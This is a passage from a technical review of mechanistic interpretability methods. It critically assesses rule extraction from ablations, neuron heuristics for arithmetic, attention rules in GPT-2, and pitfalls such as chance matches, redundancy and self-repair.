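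The way the search measures strength would produce this pattern. For example, suppose ablating a coordinate flips half of the sums whose second operand ends in 0 and no others, which comes to 5% of all sums. If the splitter rule is "second operand ends in 0", the coordinate's strength is 0.5, and the search will probably find it. If the splitter is "first operand is odd", the coordinate flips about 5% of the inputs in each group, or roughly three out of 64, and the search will usually drop it. A second coordinate that flips 60% of all sums would be found with either splitter, so a search with a false splitter mainly misses coordinates with narrow effects.

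Ablating a coordinate flips the same inputs whichever splitter led the search to it, and RuleSHAP describes those flips with the same predicates. There is therefore no obvious reason for the anchored rule to be worse.

The pooled shares may mislead because they combine runs with very different pass rates. With learned splitters, at least 84% of the rules for Qwen2-7B arithmetic pass on held-out inputs, compared with about 21% in the other five runs. Even if false splitters did not affect rule quality in any run, the pooled share would be 51% if slightly under half of the 242 agonists found with them came from Qwen2-7B arithmetic.

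A similar mix could explain why false splitters do worse on the all-data score, where 142 of their 196 rules pass (72%), compared with 1,210 of 1,343 (90%) for learned splitters. Only 30% of the rules for Qwen2-7B arithmetic pass on this score, against 97% elsewhere, so a larger proportion of agonists from that run would lower the overall pass rate. Counts for each run would test this explanation, and without them it would be rash to conclude that false splitters lead to better or worse rules.

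HANS allows a comparison within single models:

| Model | Splitter | Agonists with a rule | Median MCC | MCC of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Learned | 29 | 0.925 | 21 |
| Qwen2-7B | False | 26 | 0.899 | 17 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Learned | 26 | 0.934 | 24 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | False | 16 | 0.930 | 14 |

The false splitters again found fewer agonists, and the median quality of the rules hardly changed. Clustering without rules found more agonists than the learned rules did in both models (33 and 29), with medians of 0.924 and 0.945.

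However, high scores on HANS may not require a specific trigger. Suppose ablating a coordinate makes the model answer "non-entailment" to every question. Among the questions the model previously got right, its answer will then change exactly when the right answer is "entailment". A rule with that condition has an MCC of 1, even though the ablation only makes the model give the same answer every time. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that many of the HANS coordinates are broadly necessary for the decision.

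These results limit what one can say about the surrogate rule that started the search. The splitter helps to find coordinates with narrow effects, but a high MCC for the anchored rule is not evidence that the splitter was right. To claim that "second operand ends in 0" is grounded in a coordinate, a researcher would also have to check that the anchored rule has the same condition, or at least that the two rules cover nearly the same inputs. Otherwise, MechaRule has found a new rule for the coordinate, and the original rule is still a surrogate.

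### Chance matches

With enough coordinates and predicates to try, some will match by accident. Take the test portion with 40 inputs and four flips again, but suppose the flips are completely random. A clause that covers four of the 40 inputs reaches an MCC of at least 0.70 if it catches three or four of the flips. The probability is

$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{36}{1}+1}{\binom{40}{4}}=\frac{145}{91{,}390}\approx0.0016 .$$

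This probability is about 1 in 630 for a single clause. But if RuleSHAP could choose from 500 independent clauses of this kind, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 55%. So an agonist with no pattern in its flips would be more likely than not to get a rule that passes on the inputs used to choose it.

Held-out scoring removes most of this risk. If all 1,486 rules were accidental and each were scored on a new test of this size, only two or three would pass on average, so the 399 passes are unlikely to be mostly chance matches of this simple kind. This estimate is rough because test portions differ in size, clauses overlap, and one chance match can help several agonists pass if they flip the same inputs.

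A permutation test would measure the risk directly. An example from brain imaging, *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026), shows how thorough such a test should be. It shuffles the patients' outcomes, repeats the whole analysis, including the tuning of the model, and scores the result on held-out patients. If $n$ of $M$ shuffled analyses score at least as well as the real one, the p-value is

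$$p=\frac{n+1}{M+1}.$$

For an anchored rule, one would shuffle the flip labels among inputs with the same original outcome. This preserves the number of flips and the relationships between predicates, but breaks any link between flips and predicates. One would then select the clauses again, join them with OR, and calculate the held-out MCC. Shuffling the labels only after choosing the rule would miss the main source of chance matches, which is the choice of rule.

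The false-splitter control tests whether a good splitter helps the search. Sovrano and colleagues shuffle the success labels from which they extract the splitter, but then fit the anchored rules to real flips. The control therefore can't be used to measure how often RuleSHAP would find a convincing rule for flips that have no pattern.

Testing many rules also makes statistical significance harder to establish. With 200 shuffles, as in the Parkinson's study, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so 1,486 rules would require p-values below about 0.00003. Reaching that threshold takes nearly 30,000 shuffles for each rule.

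*ConceptTracer* (2026), a tool for matching neurons with concepts, uses a correction that takes less computation and is based on the maximum score. In MechaRule, each round of this permutation test would shuffle the labels the same way for all agonists and record the highest MCC that any of them reached. A real rule would count as significant if its MCC exceeded the recorded maximum in at least 95% of rounds. Using the same shuffle for every agonist also preserves the overlap between their flips. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) instead calculates p-values for neuron-concept matches from a formula that assumes independent scores, which would not hold for agonists that flip the same sums. Because the flips are already recorded, the permutation test would require repeated rule fitting but no further runs of the language model.

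#### Comparisons harder to pass than chance

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper produces a similar result with an untrained version of BERT, in which some combinations of internal activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests removes those correlations. Other false findings are much stronger than chance would produce, but no stronger than what the same method finds in a network with random weights.

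We would learn little about arithmetic from running MechaRule on a network with random weights, because the network would get almost no sums right and ablation would have almost no correct answers to turn wrong. Another comparison on the paper's list, a random rotation of the internal representation, suits MechaRule better. One could ablate randomly chosen directions in each MLP layer's output instead of write coordinates, then fit rules to the flips as usual. If those rules scored just as well, the success of the original rules would not be evidence that write coordinates are meaningful units.

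One could also test whether a rule is specific to its coordinate by using it to predict the flips caused by a different agonist. In one diagnostic subset for GPT-J, the agonists together turned 206 correct sums wrong, and a single coordinate accounted for 205 of them. With this much overlap, a rule for one agonist may work almost as well for many others. Such a rule probably describes which sums are easy to spoil and provides little information about any one coordinate.

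Different anchored rules can score equally well, as surrogate rules can, so the wording of the chosen rule may be unstable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) addresses a related problem for descriptions of what neurons encode. The researchers repeat the matching on resampled data and report a set of candidate concepts, with a guarantee on how often such sets contain the right one. Refitting an anchored rule on resampled inputs would similarly show whether "second operand ends in 0" keeps appearing or alternates with other conditions.

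### A readable trigger and a symbolic mechanism

Sovrano and colleagues caution that an anchored rule is evidence for a readable trigger, not proof of a symbolic mechanism. That caution would apply even if the rule passed every statistical test. In the invented model, "the result is at least 200 AND the second operand does not end in 0" predicts every flip, so its MCC is 1 on any sample that includes both kinds of outcome. Yet no component has to combine those two conditions when the model does the sum. The coordinate adds a larger number when the result is large, other components give round numbers a larger lead, and an answer flips when the lead falls below zero. The AND describes the pattern these additions produce under one particular ablation.

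## Reading rules from the components themselves

MechaRule fits its anchored rules to flipped answers, so each rule reflects the rest of the model as well as the ablated coordinate. Other researchers start with a component, examine its activations or weights, and write a rule for what activates it. Such a rule is closer to what the component does, but it may have little to do with the model's answers, so the researchers still have to show that the component affects them.

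### Neurons that respond to number patterns

Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, mostly with operands up to 300. To find the components involved, they first copied activations from one prompt's run into another's. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the equals sign's position, and the MLP layers from layer 16 onwards then produce the answer there. A probe could recover the correct answer from the model's internal state with high accuracy only at that position and from layer 16 onwards.

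In these later layers, a small fraction of the neurons had most of the effect. Nikankin and colleagues analyzed the four operators separately because the important neurons differ considerably between them. For each operator, they kept the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers, or 3,200 in total. Keeping about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness when the others were set to their mean activations.

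The whole circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. This measure divides the correct answer's logit by the highest logit, then rescales the result so that 0 corresponds to ablating everything and 1 to the full model. It isn't the percentage of sums the circuit gets right, because the circuit can score high on a sum it gets wrong. For example, if the correct answer has a logit of 19.5, a wrong answer has 20, and the ratio with everything ablated is 0.4, the circuit's faithfulness is (0.975 - 0.4) / (1 - 0.4), or about 0.96.

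#### Sorting neurons by type

Nikankin and colleagues noticed that many of the 3,200 neurons had recognisable activation patterns. Some were active when an operand or the result fell within a certain range, had a certain remainder or contained certain digits. Others were active when the two operands were equal. For division, some were most active for a small set of unrelated results.

Direct heuristics raise the logits of the right answers, while indirect heuristics respond to a single operand and often pass information to later layers. An automatic procedure compares each neuron with each candidate heuristic.

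1. Run the model on every pair of operands and record the neuron's activation at the equals sign.
2. For a direct heuristic, multiply each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives the correct answer. This logit comes from treating the output vector as if it were the final state of the residual stream, a technique called the logit lens.
3. List the prompts that meet the heuristic's condition, and let $k$ be their number.
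4. List the $k$ prompts on which the neuron has the highest values.
5. Assign the heuristic to the neuron if the two lists have at least 60% of their prompts in common.

The condition "second operand ends in 0" holds for about 9,000 of the roughly 90,000 sums. A neuron gets this label if at least 5,400 of its 9,000 highest values occur on sums that meet the condition. A neuron can have several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator in Llama3-8B received at least one.

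The 60% threshold is much stricter for some conditions than for others. About half of all sums have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would already score about 50% for that condition. If the condition covers a share $p$ of the prompts and the two lists have a share $s$ in common, the MCC between them is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{s-p}{1-p}.$$

With $s=0.6$, the MCC is 0.56 for "second operand ends in 0" and 0.20 for "first operand is even", both below the 0.70 that MechaRule requires for an anchored rule. Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold by estimating wrong and missed matches by hand. Some of the labels behind the 91% may be quite weak descriptions of their neurons.

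#### Knocking out a type

To test whether the labels predict which prompts the neurons matter for, Nikankin and colleagues took, for each heuristic, 100 prompts that met its condition and 100 that didn't. They set all the neurons with that label to zero and measured accuracy again. On average, accuracy fell more on the matching prompts. The paper gives the average drop as "29% out of 95%", presumably 29 percentage points. The 95% starting figure is puzzling because the model had supposedly solved all the chosen prompts.

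They offer two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. Some neurons miss many prompts that meet their condition, and each prompt depends on several heuristics, so the others still support the correct answer. In a second experiment, they therefore ablated neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a given prompt. This reduced accuracy much more than ablating the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, ablating 25 neurons per layer from the heuristics that applied brought accuracy close to zero at every training checkpoint they tested, from step 23,000 to step 143,000.

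The second comparison isn't entirely even, because the matching neurons were chosen for their high classification scores and the others were chosen at random. The matching set may therefore have contained stronger neurons in general. Choosing both sets by score would remove this difference.

Both experiments are also somewhat circular. The procedure labels a direct heuristic by finding the prompts on which the neuron adds most to the correct answer's logit. Setting the neuron to zero removes that contribution, so one would expect the most damage on those same prompts. The experiments do show that the contributions affect the final answer, which the logit lens alone can't establish. But they don't show that "heuristic" is the right name for what the neurons do, because removing the digit detectors proposed in *Modular Arithmetic* could have the same effect.

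Sovrano and colleagues object that the meanings of the neurons are "largely hand-assigned" and that the method works best for single-token answers. Their results don't settle whether the heuristics are real, because they ablated write coordinates. In one GPT-J subset, a single coordinate accounted for nearly all the flips, but every neuron in its layer may have added to that coordinate, so the result is compatible with many small contributions.

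The heuristics are also of limited help in predicting mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts it got wrong, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly higher on the prompts it got right. The model's success therefore seems to depend on how much each neuron contributes, which a list of if-then rules leaves out.

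### Rules in attention scores

Neurons at the equals sign can respond to "30" only because an attention head has copied information about it to that position. Sawant and Krejčí divide a head's work into which positions it attends to and what it copies from them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules for both from the weights of GPT-2 small.

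Let $x_i$ be the vector in the residual stream at position $i$. At position $t$, the head's output is

$$y_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{t,i}W_Vx_i,\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{\exp(x_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(x_t^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kx_j)} .$$

The attention weights $a_{t,i}$ add up to 1, and training fixes the query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. Friedman and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to break the vectors entering and leaving the head into features. For an input feature $k$ with direction $d_k$ and an output feature with direction $u$, they calculate two scores:

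$$\text{attention}(q,k)=d_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_Kd_k,\qquad \text{value}(k)=d_k^{\top}W_V^{\top}u .$$

The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature $q$ attends to an earlier token with feature $k$. The value score measures how much attending to $k$ activates the output feature.

When both scores are high, they give a skip-gram rule that the output feature activates if $k$ appears somewhere before $q$. One feature in the first layer has a value score of 0.139 for "If", and "then" has an attention score of 0.132 with "If". The resulting rule is that the feature activates at "then" if "If" appears earlier. This rule explains all three strongly activating passages that Friedman and colleagues show, including "If you want to take the risk, then".

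#### Absence and counting

An absence rule describes a token that stops a feature from activating. For example, another first-layer feature activates at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The value scores are 0.119 for "://" and -0.007 for "twitter", and "com" has a higher attention score with "twitter" (0.097) than with "://" (0.079).

Suppose "://" gets 0.6 of the attention in an ordinary address. If its feature has an activation of 1, it contributes 0.6 × 0.119, or about 0.071, to the output feature. If "twitter" takes half of that attention, the total is 0.3 × 0.119 - 0.3 × 0.007, or about 0.034. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the attention that "://" loses rather than from the negative value score.

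Friedman and colleagues count an absence rule only if the distracting token has a negative value score and gets a higher attention score than the token in the skip-gram rule. In this example, a token with a value score of +0.007 would reduce the activation almost as much but wouldn't count. They also give different figures for how common absence rules are, from over a quarter of first-layer features in the abstract to a majority of skip-gram features in the results.

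Some features follow a counting rule, meaning that their activation depends on how often a token appears. One first-layer feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Counting rules can also arise when some tokens promote a feature and others suppress it, so that its activation depends on their relative numbers. Friedman and colleagues found only a few examples and didn't evaluate counting rules across many features.

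#### How well the rules predict activations

To test the skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues randomly chose 100 features from each attention head. For each feature, they took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and paired each with the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. This gave 10,000 possible rules, which they ranked either by the product of the two scores or by gradients from a small set of texts. They predicted that the feature would be active if a text matched any of the rules they kept.

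The paper concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well. Ranking by gradient found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but also produced more false alarms. The fit was generally worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Input features in the first layer correspond to particular tokens, but those in later layers depend on earlier processing and must themselves be explained.

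The test is easier than it may appear because the positive examples were the texts on which the feature was most active, and the negative ones were random texts on which it was inactive. Few random texts contain "://" followed by "com", so a rule that ignores the Twitter exception would probably still do well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this choice of examples makes false alarms less likely.

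People who interpret features from lists of activating examples face a similar difficulty. The list for the web-address feature would show many addresses but few or none from Twitter, because those don't activate it. A reader would reasonably conclude that the feature detects the ends of web addresses, and would miss the exception. The weights show the exception, because in them "twitter" attracts attention without activating the feature.

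Friedman and colleagues checked this prediction for first-layer features by adding a distracting token to the start of texts that contained the relevant skip-gram. The average activation fell as they added more copies, up to four. This intervention on the input supports the absence rules as descriptions of the features. They didn't ablate any features, so it's unclear whether the "If ... then" feature affects GPT-2's output.

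### Predicates made from activations

A rule can also use activations as its conditions. In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) turn a coordinate of a layer's output into a hidden predicate, which is true when the coordinate is at or above a threshold. They build rules from these predicates, then look for words that explain them.

For each class $c$, such as sad tweets, NeuroLogic chooses the threshold $t$ that gives each coordinate $z$ the highest purity:

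$$\mathrm{Purity}(t)=\Pr[z\ge t\mid c]+\Pr[z<t\mid \text{not }c].$$

If a coordinate is above its threshold on 90% of sad tweets and below it on 80% of the others, its purity is 1.7. The maximum is 2, and a coordinate unrelated to sadness has a purity of about 1.

NeuroLogic keeps the purest coordinates for each class and records which of their predicates are true on each training example in that class. Each distinct pattern becomes a clause, and the rule joins the clauses with OR. With 15 predicates there are 32,768 possible patterns, so the first version of a rule may be little more than a record of the training examples. A decision tree then shortens the rule.

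The language experiment used DistilBERT, a model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, which sorted tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Geng and colleagues extracted a separate set of rules from each layer. The first layer's rules classified 38.9% of the test tweets correctly, the third layer's 62.8%, and the sixth layer's 80.58%. The model itself classified 80.59% correctly. The sixth layer's rules had 114 clauses across the four emotions, with an average of about four to six predicates each.

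The close match in accuracy is weaker evidence of fidelity than it seems, because both figures measure agreement with the human labels, and the rules and the model might make different mistakes. If they never erred on the same tweet, they would agree on only about 61% of tweets. Geng and colleagues report fidelity of 90.3% to 92.7% for much smaller networks on four other data sets, but those figures can't be assumed to hold for DistilBERT.

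Rules should also be accurate at the last layer, because the model has finished nearly all its computation by then. The selected coordinates had an average purity of about 1.8 there, compared with 1.1 in the first layer, so many of them nearly separated a class on their own. Rules built from them describe the model's final state but don't explain how the model reached it.

#### From activations back to words

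To translate the rules into words, Geng and colleagues masked one word at a time and checked whether any predicate in a rule changed. They paired each word that caused a change with a simple description of its position, such as near the end of the sentence or after the subject. In the first two layers, the leading sadness rule depended mostly on words such as "the", "i" and "of". By the sixth layer, it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression".

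Geng and colleagues compared the resulting keywords with EmoLex, an existing dictionary of emotional words. For sadness, NeuroLogic's keywords had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are sad with the share of sad tweets that are flagged. NeuroLogic clearly improved on a very simple method, but its score is still modest. Translating the rules into words probably lost much of what made them accurate, although F1 for one emotion isn't directly comparable with accuracy across four.

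The masking experiment tests whether a word affects a coordinate, but not whether the coordinate affects the answer. Removing "sad" might change the coordinate but change the answer through other coordinates. Geng and colleagues could have tested the coordinate's effect on the answer by replacing its activation while leaving the tweet unchanged. The rules are grounded in words that affect the model's internal state, but the necessity claim remains untested.

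### A refusal policy made of SAE features

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) wanted to know how individual training examples affect a model's decision to refuse a request. They first needed a readable account of that decision in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. To build it, they kept 75 of the 12,288 features from an SAE at layer 10, choosing those whose average activation differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts.

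Let $X$ hold the activations of the 75 features on each prompt and $Y$ the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". A ridge regression gives each feature a weight:

$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y .$$

Ridge regression rarely makes a weight exactly zero, unlike the lasso in RuleFit, so all 75 features stay in the formula. Habibi and colleagues call this formula a symbolic policy. It predicts a refusal when the weighted sum is above a cut-off chosen on the training prompts.

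The policy predicted whether the model would refuse held-out harmful prompts with 67.3% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for always predicting the more common outcome. On a sample with equal numbers of refusals and other responses, its accuracy was 63.9% against a baseline of 50%, so the features contain some information about the decision. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its accuracy was 69.6% against a baseline of 68.0%. With about 1,000 test prompts, the standard error is around 1.5 percentage points, so the last gain could easily be due to chance.

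The individual weights are hard to read as rules because each one depends on the other 74. The feature with the largest positive weight, 5.12, responds weakly to general requests for information. It has a correlation of -0.209 with refusal, although its weight alone would suggest that the model tends to refuse such requests. This can happen when two features usually rise together. A regression might give them weights of 5 and -6, and prompts that activate either one would then tend to have lower scores. Habibi and colleagues think the positive weight compensates for large negative weights elsewhere.

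Some negative weights point to a real pattern. One belongs to a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. The model refused 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with 42.9% overall. This pattern can help find gaps in the model's safeguards, but it is a correlation, and the model may comply because of other properties those prompts share.

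Habibi and colleagues used interventions to choose the layer. Adding a direction associated with refusal at layer 10 induced refusals in 93.8% of cases. This suggests that changes at that layer can affect the decision, but it doesn't test any of the 75 features. They describe the policy as a "low-capacity surrogate" and don't claim that it captures the whole decision. The policy resembles a surrogate rule with SAE features in place of predicates, and expressing it in terms of internal features didn't make it accurate or causal.

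#### The retraining experiment

The policy's main purpose was to help select training data. Habibi and colleagues assembled 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each example, they simulated a single training step and estimated how the policy's weights would change. The estimate separates changes in the features' activations, $\Delta X$, from changes in the log-probability of refusal, $\Delta Y$:

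$$\Delta W\approx \underbrace{U^{-1}\big[(\Delta X)^{\top}(Y-XW)-X^{\top}(\Delta X)W\big]}_{\text{from the features}}+\underbrace{U^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta Y}_{\text{from the log-probability}},\qquad U=X^{\top}X+\lambda I .$$

Some examples mainly affected features that had little to do with their content. Habibi and colleagues removed such examples once by a numerical criterion and once by human review of the flagged examples. They then trained a model on each reduced set and had a language model judge the trained models' responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

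| Training | Correct responses | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 85.0% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 97% |
| Examples removed by the numerical criterion | 80.0% | 96% |
| Examples removed after human review | 84.0% | 96% |

Human review improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points (nine of 200 responses) over training on all 200 examples, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless prompts. The numerical criterion changed the number of correct responses by only one. None of the additional training raised accuracy above the original model's, though it did make the model refuse far more of the harmful prompts.

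Habibi and colleagues also scored all 5,000 prompts using the probability of "I can't". By this measure, accuracy was 84.3% after training on all the examples, 84.2% with the numerical criterion and 86.7% after human review. The larger sample makes the benefit of human review more credible, but the experiment doesn't show that the policy caused it. The reviewers may have recognised unsuitable examples from their content, and the reduced sets differed in size and in the balance of harmful and harmless requests. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no comparison with random removals, used a single training seed, and selected and tested examples with overlapping pools of prompts.

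### Sources, interventions and coverage

The four methods use internal information in very different ways, and the figures for coverage describe different things.

| Study | Where the rule comes from | What the researchers changed | What the rules cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Neuron activations across operand pairs, together with output vectors | Set groups of neurons to zero | At least one label for 91% of 3,200 selected neurons per operator in Llama3-8B |
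| Friedman and colleagues | Query-key and value scores, with gradients in one version | Added distracting tokens to texts | Activity of most sampled attention features, with around 100 rules each |
| Geng and colleagues | Activation thresholds that separate classes | Masked words in tweets | 80.58% of emotion labels, using the last layer |
| Habibi and colleagues | A regression from 75 SAE features to the log-probability of refusal | Removed training examples; did not ablate the 75 features | 67.3% of refusal decisions on harmful prompts, against a baseline of 62.6% |

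NeuroLogic's rules come closest to the accuracy of the model they describe, but Geng and colleagues didn't intervene on the coordinates that the rules use. Friedman and colleagues derive their rules most directly from the weights, but those rules predict a feature's activity, not the model's output. Only Nikankin and colleagues disabled the components that their rules describe and measured the effect on the model's answers. Their evidence therefore comes closest to supporting the anchoring claim, although they measured average accuracy after ablating groups of neurons and didn't predict which individual answers would flip.

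Reading a component's activations could also help explain an anchored rule. For the invented coordinate in the previous section, sorting prompts by activation would give the rule "the result is at least 200", and comparing this with the anchored rule would show which condition comes from the rest of the model. MechaRule already records enough to identify the flipped sums, so this comparison would require only one addition, each agonist's activations on the same prompts.

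## When an ablation result misleads

The evidence for an anchored rule is that answers change when researchers ablate a coordinate. But answers can change for reasons unrelated to the rule, and ablating a component that matters can leave every answer unchanged. Replacement values and unnatural activations cause some of these errors, but others would remain even with a perfect replacement.

### General damage

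Sovrano and colleagues found a coordinate in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B with a strength of 1.00 and a selectivity of -0.03. When it was ablated, the model got 3% of the covered sums right and none of the uncovered ones. The coordinate may be essential for all arithmetic, or for producing any sensible text. If it is essential for any sensible text, the flips caused by ablating it are not evidence about how the model adds.

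Ablating a single coordinate of the residual stream can change how the next layer reads all the others, because of normalisation. Before each layer reads the stream, the model divides it by a measure of its overall size, usually the root mean square of its coordinates or something close to it. Suppose a stream has 100 coordinates, one with a value of 100 and the rest with values of 1. The root mean square is about 10, so the next layer reads each of the smaller coordinates as about 0.10. If an ablation lowers the large coordinate to 20, the root mean square falls to about 2.2, and the layer reads each of the other 99 as about 0.45, more than four times its usual value.

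Language models have unusually large activations of this kind, known as outlier features. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, mention them as an obstacle to running models at low numerical precision. Mean ablation would hardly change an outlier that has nearly the same value on every prompt, so size alone doesn't make a coordinate dangerous to ablate. To judge the coordinate in layer 4, one would need to know its size and how far the replacement moves it.

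The most direct check is to measure how well the ablated model predicts ordinary text that has nothing to do with sums. Let $p$ be the original model's probability for each actual next token and $p_j$ the probability after ablating coordinate $j$. Over $T$ tokens, the average increase in loss is

$$\Delta L_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p_j(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

An increase of 0.02 means the model typically gives the actual token about 2% less probability, which is negligible. An increase of 3.5 means it gives the token about 1/33 of the original probability, and such a model would write mostly nonsense. The replacement should be the coordinate's average on ordinary text, because its average on sums may be abnormal for such text. Ablating other coordinates in the same layer would show how large an increase to expect. Sovrano and colleagues don't report such a check.

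#### Evidence from a second task

Qwen2-7B's results provide some evidence against general damage, since only nine of its 135 agonists for arithmetic are also among its 120 for harmful requests. A coordinate that the model needs for all text should be on both lists, because a model that writes nonsense gives neither correct sums nor harmful instructions.

The strongest agonists are better evidence of this than the totals. In the exhaustive test on one splitter rule, 48 coordinates each made at least half of the correct sums wrong in one of the two groups when ablated, and the group search found all 48. At most nine of them can be on the list for harmful requests, so ablating each of at least 39 spoils sums without stopping many harmful completions. The effect of those 39 on sums therefore can't be explained by damage severe enough to garble all of the model's output.

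Milder damage could still explain the result, because one wrong digit spoils a sum, while a harmful answer can contain several mistakes and still be harmful. Asking the ablated model to copy a number from the prompt would be a fairer comparison, since copying is about as easy to spoil as addition but requires no arithmetic.

The nine shared coordinates also need an explanation. Two random draws from the model's 100,352 write coordinates, each the size of these lists, would share about 0.16 coordinates on average. Nine is a small share of either list, but it is more than 50 times the overlap expected by chance. Some of the nine may do general damage, and we can't tell from the count alone whether the coordinate in layer 4 is one of them.

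#### Union coverage

That question matters because of MechaRule's most impressive result. According to Sovrano and colleagues, ablating the agonists eliminates every correct sum in all three models and between 97.6% and 100.0% of harmful completions. This could suggest that they ablated all the agonists at once, but the measure behind these figures is union coverage, for which they ablate one agonist at a time. If $J$ is the set of agonists, union coverage is

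$$\mathrm{Cov}(J)=\Pr_x\big[\text{ablating } j \text{ alone flips } x \text{ for at least one } j\in J\big].$$

Suppose $J$ contains only the coordinate in layer 4. It flips 97% of the covered sums and 100% of the uncovered ones in the test set, so the union coverage is already between 97% and 100%. The other 134 agonists can add at most three percentage points. Union coverage of 100% could therefore come from 135 narrow mechanisms that together account for all of the model's arithmetic, or from one coordinate that breaks nearly everything.

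Union coverage also tends to be high when there are many agonists, because adding one can never lower it. If each of 135 coordinates flipped a random 5% of sums, independently of the others, union coverage would be $1-0.95^{135}$, or 99.9%, even though each coordinate would be far below MechaRule's threshold of 0.2.

Sovrano and colleagues point out that the 100% figure for GPT-J covers only the 2% of prompts the model gets right, or roughly 7,200 sums. One coordinate also accounted for nearly all the flips in the GPT-J subset described earlier.

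Union coverage would be easy to recalculate without the few broadest coordinates, because MechaRule has already recorded which inputs each agonist flips. If coverage in Qwen2-7B stayed near 100% after excluding every coordinate whose ablation also damages ordinary text, that would be much better evidence that correct sums depend on components specific to arithmetic.

### Redundancy

The opposite error is to conclude that a component does nothing because ablating it changes nothing. Suppose two components each support the right answer. In the truth table below, the third column shows the case where either one is enough, and the fourth shows the case where the model needs both.

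| First component | Second component | Answer if either is enough | Answer if both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Right | Right |
| Ablated | Intact | Right | Wrong |
| Intact | Ablated | Right | Wrong |
| Ablated | Ablated | Wrong | Wrong |

Single ablations test only the two middle rows. They identify both components when both are needed and neither when either is enough.

The same pair of components can be redundant on one sum but not on another, because the right answer's lead over other answers varies. With one component removed, the model may still get an easy sum right but get a harder one wrong, even if the component contributes equally to both.

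Nikankin and colleagues argue that several heuristics support the same sum. If so, redundancy is likely in real models. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that redundant safety mechanisms may explain why single ablations turned at most about a third of safe responses into harmful ones.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, reports a more direct test in a small ten-layer model. Ablating four, six or all eight attention heads in one layer left accuracy close to normal, but this result is averaged over the choice of layer. If ablating one layer's heads lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points and ablating those in any of the other nine layers had no effect, the average would fall by only five points.

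If two redundant components are in the same layer, MechaRule's search would leave a trace of the redundancy. Ablating a group that contains both components flips the model's decision on many inputs, but once the search puts them in different halves, ablating either half alone does not. The search then drops both halves, leaving a record of a strong group with two weak halves. Redundancy between components in different layers would leave no trace, because MechaRule never ablates two layers together.

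Ablating pairs would reveal both cases, but Qwen2-7B has about five billion pairs of write coordinates. A researcher could start with pairs from groups that lost their effect when split, or with coordinates that make similar contributions to the same answers. A researcher could also ablate a whole group and restore one member at a time. When either component is enough, restoring one brings the right answer back, so this method finds components that single ablations miss. It fails when both are needed, because restoring only one changes nothing.

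### Self-repair

A model can also compensate for an ablation when other components change their behavior in response, which researchers call self-repair. They detect it by comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect also includes the responses of later layers. One might expect an important component's total effect to be larger than its direct effect, because losing the component should disrupt those layers too.

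In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating a layer often lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer had contributed to it. They ablated layers of Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, on 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a person plays. When they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The model compensated in these ways even though DeepMind had trained it without dropout, which randomly disables components during training. Earlier researchers had guessed that models learn to compensate from dropout.

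McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. A component passes on its input, so $x=u$, and the output is $y=x+f(x,u)$. Consider two possibilities for $f$:

$$f=-x\quad\text{(erasure)},\qquad f=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\quad\text{(self-repair)}.$$

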